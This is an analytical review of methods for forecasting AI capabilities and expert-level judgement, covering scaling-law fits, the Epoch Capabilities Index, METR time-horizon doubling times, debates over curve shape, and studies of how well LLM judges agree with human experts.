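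Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of public models on 12 benchmarks in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They conclude that no single curve describes all the models adequately, because model families differ in how much skill they gain from the same size and data. The size of that difference also varies by skill. A rising line through several families may therefore partly reflect a change in which companies released models.

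Forecasting scores during reinforcement learning also requires choosing a curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to such scores. One rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, and the other levels off towards a maximum. Both fitted well, but their predictions diverge beyond the fitted range, and which one predicted later scores better depended on the training run and the benchmark.

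### Hints for tasks that small models fail

If small models all score near zero, their scores show no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this by making the task easier by degrees. They take problems with worked solutions and give the model part of the solution, either its opening (without the final answer) or the whole text with some words blanked out. In a third version, a stronger model influences the choice of each word. The hint level, H, measures how much help the model gets, and at H = 0 the task is unchanged.

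With enough help, even weak models get some problems right, and their scores rise smoothly as H increases. Extra help acts much like extra compute, so one formula can describe both:

score = low + (high − low) × σ(p × log C + q × H + r)

Here σ is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1, C is compute, and the remaining letters and the two limits are fitted constants. The full version also has a minimum score for models too weak to show any trend. The researchers fit the formula to small models at every hint level, then set H to zero and C to the compute of the large model whose score they want to predict.

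One test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with one recipe. Based on models trained with at most 10^20 operations, the forecast with hints came within 3 points of the true GSM8K score, 25.9%, of a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times more. An ordinary curve fitted to the same smaller models was 13 points too low. In another family, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints missed by 3 points. Across all the families and benchmarks reported, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

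The method still needs good data. On the Delphi models, its average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several training runs for most model sizes, but 10.2 points when they used one run per size. Delphi was also the only proper series of models among the five families.

Hints are harder to design for quality judgement. An expert's written reasons for preferring one proposal are the closest equivalent to a worked solution, but they often give away the verdict. A hint such as "look at the control group" also makes the task easier, because the model only has to check a criterion instead of choosing one. Scores might rise smoothly with such hints and still be of little use for predicting performance without them. The method's success on mathematics problems doesn't show that it will work for quality judgement, but it might, and researchers could test whether it predicts how well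 larger models judge quality.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI proposed a way to predict human-level performance from loss without using any benchmark. They asked how much compute it would take to train a model whose work an expert could not tell from a person's. The method, known as the Direct Approach, assumes that a model whose work is indistinguishable from a competent person's must be at least as competent.

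Loss enters through the difficulty of telling the two apart. The loss above E, or L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text. The evidence adds up as the judge reads. A human judge picks up less of it, so Barnett and Besiroglu introduce a "slowdown" factor for how many times more text a person needs. Roughly,

tokens needed = slowdown × ln(odds required) ÷ (L − E)

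To be 90% sure, a judge needs odds of 9 to 1, and ln(9) is about 2.2. If L − E is 0.01, a perfect judge needs about 2.2 / 0.01 = 220 tokens. An expert with a slowdown of 50 needs about 11,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper. The scaling law gives the compute at which L − E falls to 0.01.

The result is an upper bound on compute, because a model can be competent without resembling a person. For example, a program can play Go superbly in a style that no human would use. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, calls the approach elegant but says this point should be made more clearly. The review adds that the bound depends on the scaling law continuing to hold.

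The review also objects to several of the assumptions. The scaling law has so many adjustable constants that it may be overfitted. The mathematics treats language as a process with stable statistics, which may not suit texts that contain new discoveries. Human judges might learn to correct for their slowness, and they probably misread some evidence rather than just absorbing it slowly. A model might also write almost perfectly except for a rare, obvious blunder, so that the evidence would arrive all at once.

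A larger practical problem is that the bound is very sensitive to its inputs. With both exponents in the scaling law at 0.3, making the model pass for human over ten times as much text takes nearly five million times the compute. Barnett and Besiroglu estimated the slowdown factor at about 10 to 289, a range that by itself moves the bound by almost ten orders of magnitude. To narrow it, they proposed an experiment in which volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who had written it. They also relied on little more than intuition to estimate how long a model must pass for human on a given task, and called their estimates highly speculative.

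Applying the method to quality judgement would require text that experts write when they judge, such as referee reports. A model that imitated those reports perfectly would also reproduce the reviewers' errors and disagreements. It would judge as well as a single expert, but the argument does not establish when it would match a panel.

### Why agreement with experts is harder to extrapolate

Most of these studies used benchmarks with answer keys. Expert judgments are a noisier key, and the noise flattens the measured trend. In the earlier example, even a perfect judge agreed with a single expert on only 78% of pairs. If the expert's errors are spread evenly across the pairs and are independent of the model's, a model that improves from guessing to perfection appears to go from 50% to 78%, and a real gain of 10 percentage points appears as 5.6.

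Expert labels are also expensive, so test sets tend to be small. If a model agrees with the expert on 65% of 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 6.6 points, which is more than the 5.6-point gain. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 2,200 pairs. Testing every model on the same pairs makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but the scores still depend on which pairs the researchers chose.

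Averaging over many tasks gives a smoother curve. *EdgeBench* (2026), which tracks how AI agents improve as they spend longer working in an environment, found that the error of its fitted curve fell steadily as the number of tasks averaged rose from one to 134. But a smooth average doesn't mean that each task in it is predictable, as *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* notes about its own average of five benchmarks. A clear trend in the average across law, medicine and physics therefore doesn't show that judgement in law follows the same trend.

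The ceiling causes a different kind of trouble. Krajewski and colleagues assumed that a large enough model could reach 100%, and offered a version with a lower limit for benchmarks that contain wrong or ambiguous answers. With expert ratings, the limit is certainly below 100%, and usually nobody knows by how much. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, agree with an expert on 58%, 62% and 66% of pairs. An S-curve with a ceiling of 78% and one with a ceiling of 100% both pass within half a point of all three scores, but they give different forecasts:

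| Assumed ceiling | Extra compute to reach 70% (one expert) | Extra compute to reach 75% (average of three experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 11 times | 1,100 times |
| 100% | 5 times | 42 times |

The two expert bars come from the same earlier example. The choice of ceiling only modestly changes when the model matches one expert, but it changes the compute needed to match the panel by a factor of about 25. The scores so far are compatible with both curves, so calculating the fit to more decimal places would not help. Researchers can do better by having several experts rate the same items, estimating the ceiling from how much the experts agree, and fixing it before they fit the curve. This takes more expert time, and the cost of that time already keeps the test sets small.

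## Trends in general capability over time

Many forecasters plot capability against time rather than compute, because extending that trend gives a date directly. A single benchmark rarely covers a long enough period for this, because models soon score close to 100%. The two best-known trend lines avoid this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, and METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

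### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The ECI starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty, since few people test old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method on 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the table. They assume that

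score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the S-curve 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope is steep when all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, so that a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

Suppose researchers tried model A only on an easy benchmark, model C only on a hard one, and model B on both.

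| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | – |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | – | 73% |

If the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0 and both slopes are 1, a score of 73% on this curve means the model is one unit above the benchmark, 88% means two units above, and 27% means one unit below. Model A is therefore at 1 and model B at 2. B is one unit below the hard benchmark, so that benchmark is at 3, and C, one unit above it, is at 4. The method places C three units above A, although they took no test in common.

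Real scores never fit the model exactly, and nobody knows the slopes in advance, so a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. To choose one scale, Ho and colleagues fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The published index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

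The capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), although the fit uses no information about dates or compute. A year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. More recent models have done better than a straight line would suggest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, higher than an earlier trend for its type of model predicted.

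The index's main simplification is to represent everything a model can do with one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and several scored lower than predicted on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The index can therefore rise without any change in the skill a forecaster cares about.

The top of the scale is also the least certain part. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. Perfect scores add to the uncertainty. The S-curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply unlimited capability and has to be trimmed before the curve is fitted. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, trimming to 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark, while trimming to 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.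 *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a way of fitting the index that gives better-justified uncertainty ranges. However, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the trimming still affects the results.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method involves timing people as well as testing models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from picking out a file in a few seconds to projects of many hours. They paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of them, and used the average time of the successful attempts at a task as its length.

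They then had each AI model attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the length of the task for a person, β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was roughly a fifth as long. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore have a success curve like this:

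| Length of task for a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 25 hours | 6% |

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the line fitted to models released since 2019 implied that the horizon doubled every seven months.

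A model with a one-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for an hour. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so the length of a task depends heavily on who does it. METR (2026) adds that all its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration.

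### Why the doubling time fell

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. Setting this beside the original seven months suggests a large acceleration, but two things changed at once. METR had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the new figure left out the older models. METR's results allow the two effects to be separated:

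| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The new-suite figure for 2019 onwards uses old-suite results for the earliest models.)

Leaving out models from before 2023 shortens the doubling time on the old suite by 31 days, and changing the suite shortens it by another 34 days. Roughly half of the decrease therefore reflects faster progress in recent years, and the rest comes mainly from measuring similar models with different tasks.

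The change of tasks had this effect because it lowered METR's estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. OpenAI released these models 21 months apart, so the doubling time between them fell from 5.2 months to 3.6. METR considers the new suite better overall but thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and so a slightly different underlying trend.

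Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The fall from 4.3 months to 3.6 is weak evidence of further acceleration, because the tasks had changed again and January's 95% interval, 3.5 to 5.3 months, already included 3.6. The evidence for rapid growth itself is much stronger.

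Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about these times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

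The doubling time is more stable because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the slope. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

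A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 models to replace METR's straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models' time horizons passed through this range between late 2023 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated their progress in that period. But growth did not slow afterwards. On METR's January figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling about every 3.7 months.

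### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Extending a trend in a straight line assumes a constant rate of improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested that assumption on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and scored each on how well it predicted later models, mainly over the next six months. It then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process.

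Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upwards also predicted well, so the test didn't establish a precise rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

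Changes in the tests could account for some of the apparent acceleration. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If these separate strong models more sharply than older benchmarks did, steady progress will look like a speed-up. The ECI's slopes should correct for this, but only as far as the same S-curve fits every benchmark. The ECI and the time horizon both include newer tests of the same kinds of skill, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

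None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off, but the test compared steady growth with faster growth and was not designed to detect an approaching plateau. Two months earlier, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) had argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau was plausible. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models and estimated that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential.

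That comparison favours the sigmoid for reasons unrelated to which curve will forecast better. The sigmoid has three adjustable constants, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues also fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives short horizons as much weight as long ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

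Later measurements went well above the fitted curve. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's figures at the time gave a time horizon of 94 minutes for a leading model in April 2025 and 138 minutes for another in August, so a sigmoid that passes near them levels off at between three and four hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. That estimate comes from METR's newer suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion would bring it to only five or six hours. The Opus 4.6 estimate alone would not rule out the sigmoid, because its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27-hour figure for November 2026 leaves little doubt that this particular sigmoid was wrong.

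Ge and colleagues offered a second model, which multiplies one S-curve for a model's basic ability by another for its reasoning. When a newer technology takes over as an older one levels off, the product of their curves can look exponential for years. This model put the inflection for reasoning in June 2026 and stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. Doubling every seven months from 50 minutes in March 2025 gives about four hours by then, so actual progress was faster than both curves. But the underlying idea still holds. If growth depends on a series of breakthroughs, a smooth past trend is little evidence of whether the next one will come.

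Scott Alexander accepts in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) that every exponential eventually flattens, but he points out that this doesn't tell anyone when. Official forecasters predicted for years that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it kept growing. Airspeed records did level off, at about 3,500 km/h, but only after several generations of engines. Alexander thinks anyone who expects AI progress to flatten before some level should either model the causes of that progress or use a default rule for trends they don't understand.

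Alexander suggests using Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the law's simplest form, a trend that is *T* years old has a *T* ÷ (*T* + *s*) chance of lasting another *s* years. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019. Seven years later, its chance of lasting two more years is 7 ÷ 9, or 78%.

This is a useful answer to people who treat the word "sigmoid" as a forecast, but the number depends on when the trend began. Epoch AI's best fit has a separate line for reasoning models, the first of which appeared in September 2024. Counted from then, the trend is about two years old and has only an even chance of lasting two more. Alexander's list of mistaken predictions of flattening can't show how often such predictions fail, because Alexander picked only predictions that had failed.

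Growth might also speed up further. METR notes that an AI able to do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so at some point it would have to grow faster than any exponential. METR has little data on when or how sharply that would happen.

### Whether the scales have equal units

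Claims that AI progress is accelerating depend on a one-point gain representing the same improvement anywhere on the scale. A thermometer has this property, since the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. No measure of AI capability is known to have it, so saying that progress is "twice as fast" may have no fixed meaning.

The spacing between models on the ECI comes from the choice of S-curve. The formula counts a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88% on every benchmark with the same slope. A differently shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. For example, if yearly readings of 130, 140 and 160 became 130, 145 and 160 on the new scale, the ranking would stay the same, but the yearly gain would be a steady 15 points instead of doubling from 10 to 20.

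*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities had advanced at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the result is hard to check. Even with complete evidence, the ratio would compare rates of gain in ECI points, and would not show that the models' underlying ability was growing twice as fast. A reasonable alternative to the ECI's curve would probably change the ratio but still show some acceleration, though this is not guaranteed.

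The time horizon measures capability in units of human time. It rose from 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 720 for Opus 4.6, and that gain of 400 minutes is larger than all previous AI progress measured the same way. Counted in doublings, the step is 1.2, compared with 6.5 between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The count in doublings is easier to believe, but the data don't require it. Ho and colleagues give a formula for converting between the ECI and the time horizon, in which the horizon grows exponentially as the ECI rises linearly, so the same progress can look steady on the ECI and explosive in minutes.

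A forecaster can reply that extrapolation doesn't require equal units, only a scale on which past progress has been regular and the expert bar can be located. Suppose the best model's horizon was 15 minutes two years ago, 1 hour last year and 4 hours now, and that the bar is 16 hours. The horizon has quadrupled each year, so if the trend continues it will reach the bar next year. At the most recent gain of 3 hours a year, it would take four years, but a constant yearly gain doesn't fit the earlier rise of only 45 minutes. The logarithmic scale is preferable here because past progress is regular on it, whether or not each doubling represents an equal gain in ability.

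This is a good defence of the time horizon and a partial defence of the ECI, but it still assumes that the spacing of the measurements is reliable. If we can only be sure that each model ranked above the one before, there's no slope to extend, and the one-year and four-year forecasts fit the record equally well.

Rankings alone support fewer conclusions, but some useful ones remain. Researchers can establish that a model has passed a human standard by testing it and experts on the same items. If a panel of experts sets a higher standard than a single expert on the same test, they can conclude that a model will match the single expert no later than it matches the panel. They can also count the months between the dates when two standards were passed, because time, unlike rank, is measured in equal units. They cannot predict when the next standard will be passed, or tell whether a model ranked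 just below a standard is close to meeting it or still has most of the improvement to make.

### Both lines rest mostly on checkable tasks

All the tasks in Kwa and colleagues' original suite were scored automatically. Epoch AI notes that the three measures showing acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. METR's November update added some more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports, but its time horizons of up to 27 hours come from tasks with checkable answers.

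Kwa and colleagues examined whether messier tasks follow a different trend. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that messy work follows the same trend after a delay. However, a program could score even the messiest of these tasks, so the result doesn't extend to work that a program can't score.

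Evidence from inside AI companies suggests a wider gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and compared them with the companies' data on their own research work. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These factors are rough because they depend on the conversion and compare different kinds of task.

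If both horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33- to 41-fold gap amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If the internal horizon is growing more slowly, the delay lengthens every month, and the date predicted by the benchmark trend is increasingly too early.

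Quality judgement is further from METR's tasks than this internal work is. A forecaster who uses the ECI or time horizon trend to predict it has to assume that judgement improves along with checkable skills, and has to assume a rate at which it follows them. Neither trend can be used to estimate that rate, which requires repeating tests of judgement on successive models.

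## Agreement with expert ratings as models get stronger

Researchers can test whether judgement improves with general capability by having weaker and stronger models rate the same work and comparing each model's ratings with those of experts. Stronger models agree with experts more in some fields but hardly more in others, and some apparent gains have causes other than better judgement.

### Research ideas

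The best evidence for the forecast comes from InsightPro, a database of findings and open problems that agents consult when writing research proposals. In December 2026, Liu and colleagues compared five judge models with three human experts on 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra had written all the ideas, working within six systems on 12 areas of AI research. The experts scored each idea on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness (whether the argument holds together), without knowing which system had produced it.

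Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The weakest judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, correlated with the experts at 0.43, and the strongest, GPT-6 Astra, at 0.59. The five models ranked in the same order as in a separate ranking of how well they write research ideas. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 Astra agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with one another, and take this as support for using it as a judge.

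Whether this makes it as good as an expert depends on a detail missing from the paper. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they compared each model with one expert at a time or with the experts' average. If experts correlate at 0.57, the formulas for the agreement ceiling give these bars:

| Who is judging | Correlation with one expert | Correlation with the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.57 | 0.67 |
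| Another panel of three | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| A perfect judge | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The paper does not specify whether GPT-6 Astra's agreement of 0.59 was measured against one expert at a time or against the experts' average. If it was measured against one expert at a time, the model has matched a single expert but not a panel. If it was measured against the average, the model falls short of the 0.67 that a fourth expert would reach, so it judges research ideas less well than one expert does.

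The sample is also small. With 72 ideas, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.59 on one quality runs from about 0.41 to 0.72. Averaging over six qualities narrows it, though probably not by much, because ideas that score well on one quality tend to score well on others. The difference between 0.59 and 0.57 therefore means nothing. The rise from the weakest judge to the strongest is more credible, because five models would fall into the expected order by luck only about once in 60 tries. (Two of them were roughly tied as writers, so either order of those two counts.)

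Experts and models may agree partly because both respond to how an idea is presented. Liu and colleagues did not rewrite the ideas into a common format, so both could have rewarded the more detailed ones. In a separate test, agents expanded short descriptions of ideas into full plans without changing the core idea. With the multi-agent version of the system, the average soundness score from two judge models rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5. Scores for contribution changed little, and scores for importance fell slightly.

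Liu and colleagues infer that soundness scores depend mainly on the amount of detail and have little to do with the quality of the idea. This may underrate the judge models, because a plan that states its assumptions is easier to defend than a sketch, and the agents could look up more literature while they expanded the proposal. Still, soundness scores could rise from year to year only because models write longer proposals. Soundness was also the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

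These results show how agreement varies with model strength, not how it changes over time. The five judge models come from four developers and were all available in late 2026. To estimate a yearly rate of improvement, a forecaster would have to place each model on a general scale such as the ECI and assume that the relationship between agreement and position on that scale stays the same from year to year.

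### When models agree with one another

Counterspeech challenges hate speech by replying to it instead of removing it. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested how well 12 open models could judge such replies. It used 1,400 human-written replies that experts had scored for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and whether someone could post them without editing. The models ranged from 7 billion to 141 billion parameters, with a smaller and a larger one from each of six families.

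Agreement with the experts was low. The best kappa was 0.19 when models scored one reply at a time and 0.25 when they chose between two replies to the same message. On whether a reply was ready to post, no model agreed with the experts more than random answers might on either task.

This result may not reflect how well current models agree with experts. All 12 models tested are much older than GPT-6 Astra, and four of them gave every reply the lowest score in nearly every test. The experts gave 95% of replies a 1 or a 2 out of 5 for coherence, which left little variation for the models to detect. Alali and colleagues also had only one expert score per reply for each quality, so we can't tell from their data how closely two experts would have agreed.

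The more useful finding concerns the models' agreement with one another. Alali and colleagues compared every other model with OLMo 2 32B, which had the best average agreement with the experts on pairs of replies to the same message. On those pairs its average kappa was 0.11 with the experts and 0.39 with the other models. Larger models agreed with it far more than smaller ones did, as these figures for coherence show:

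| Size of model | Average kappa with experts | Average kappa with OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Large | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Large models agreed with experts only 0.05 more than small models did, but their agreement with another model was 0.28 higher. In one test of whether replies were ready to post, OLMo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B had an agreement of 0.75 with each other, while both agreed with the experts slightly less than expected by chance.

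Models can agree without being right because they share errors. They learn from much of the same text, so they may pick up the same biases, such as favoring a certain tone. Suppose 20% of the variance in each model's scores comes from quality, 20% from biases that all the models share and 60% from the model's own errors. If the shared biases are unrelated to quality, two models' scores correlate at 0.40. Now suppose that in the next generation quality still accounts for 20% of the variance, but shared biases account for 50% and each model's own errors for 30%. Two models' scores then correlate at 0.70, but each model's scores still correlate with quality at √0.20, or about 0.45.

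A chart of agreement among models would show great progress between these two generations, although their judgement had not improved at all. A team might be tempted to measure progress this way because ratings from another model cost almost nothing. It might compare a cheap judge model with a stronger one, find that their agreement rises each year, and mistakenly report that automated judging is becoming reliable.

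Liu and colleagues' scores show a related pattern. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded ideas that the multi-agent system had produced with each of the two models. On all six measures, each judge model gave a higher average score to the ideas it had written itself. The gap was widest for soundness:

| Judge model | Ideas written by GPT-6 Astra | Ideas written by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
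| GPT-6 Astra | 3.93 | 3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.65 | 3.87 |

This need not be favouritism, because a model that rates ideas with certain features as more sound will probably put those features into its own ideas. But it means the choice of judge model can determine which writer scores higher. The comparison with human experts can't show which judge was right, because GPT-6 Astra wrote all 72 ideas in it.

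Agreement with experts can depend as much on how researchers elicit a judgement as on which model they use. When Alali and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 72B choose the more coherent of two replies, its kappa was 0.25. When they had it score each reply separately and derived its choice from the scores, its kappa was 0.35. The same change raised Mixtral 8×7B's kappa from 0.07 to 0.34. Both increases are larger than the gain from small to large models, so a forecaster who combines studies with different formats could easily mistake the effect of a change in method for a trend.

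### Judging with a reference answer

Several of the counterspeech models also took part in the study by Han and colleagues, in which people and models compared answers with a reference answer. Three of the larger ones had very different results in the two studies:

| Model | Kappa with people, given a reference answer | Highest kappa with experts on counterspeech |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.81 | 0.28 |
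| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.79 | 0.35 |

The comparison is rough because the two studies used different categories and different people. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a model's success at matching answers to a key is a poor predictor of how well it will judge work that has no key.

Han and colleagues' results also show that agreement does not always rise with general capability. Llama 3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.790, slightly below the 0.798 of the 70B version. Mixtral 8×22B, from 2024, ranked above GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The chat version of GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.809 with the average human score, compared with 0.880 for the much older Llama 3 70B.

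A likely reason is that all these models can tell whether an answer matches the key, but they differ in how strictly they mark partial answers. Greater capability doesn't make a model's strictness more like a person's, so agreement can stop rising before it reaches the ceiling, which is about 0.89 for this task.

### Objective and subjective preferences

Most comparisons of judge models mix differences in size with differences in training. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided this by giving the same training to three models from one family, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model learned to predict which of two answers had received more votes, using about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers then measured the models' loss on three kinds of test.

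In the adversarial tests, one of the two answers contained a planted error or was well written but missed the point. Loss on these tests fell steadily with more training for models of every size. In the objective tests, one answer was correct and the other was not. The smallest model improved on none of these six tests, the middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the largest improved on all six. In the subjective tests, people or GPT-4 had picked the answer they preferred. More training brought no lasting improvement on these at any model size, and the largest model did not clearly beat the middle one.

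Skill on checkable tasks improved with scale, but the prediction of preferences did not. This is weaker evidence against the forecast than it appears, because part of the problem lay with the preferences themselves. Members of the public and GPT-4 both tended to favour style, such as length and formatting, while the models relied on style less as they grew. Early in training, a model identified the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one and 57% when it was the shorter one. As training continued, accuracy rose only when the preferred answer was shorter.

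After adjusting for length and formatting, Wang and colleagues found that the largest model did beat the middle one, except on GPT-4's choices. More training data still didn't help, and they have no firm explanation. The adjustment made little difference on ratings by trained annotators who followed guidelines, so style can't account for the flat trend in those ratings.

A later experiment allows a rough comparison of the two rates of improvement. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models further on about 800,000 preference pairs. The larger model's average accuracy on five objective tests was 5.4 points higher than the smaller one's (74.8% compared with 69.4%). Its accuracy on the public's preferences was 2.1 points higher (68.9% compared with 66.8%).

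The gain on preferences was about 2 points, compared with about 5 on objective tests. Noise in people's choices hides part of the gain on preferences. If a perfect judge could match those choices only 78% of the time, as in the earlier example with a single expert, the 2-point gain would represent nearly 4 points of real improvement. Judging preferences would then have improved at between 40% and 70% of the rate for objective tests. This is only a rough guide to expert judgement, because the choices came from ordinary users of a chatbot website.

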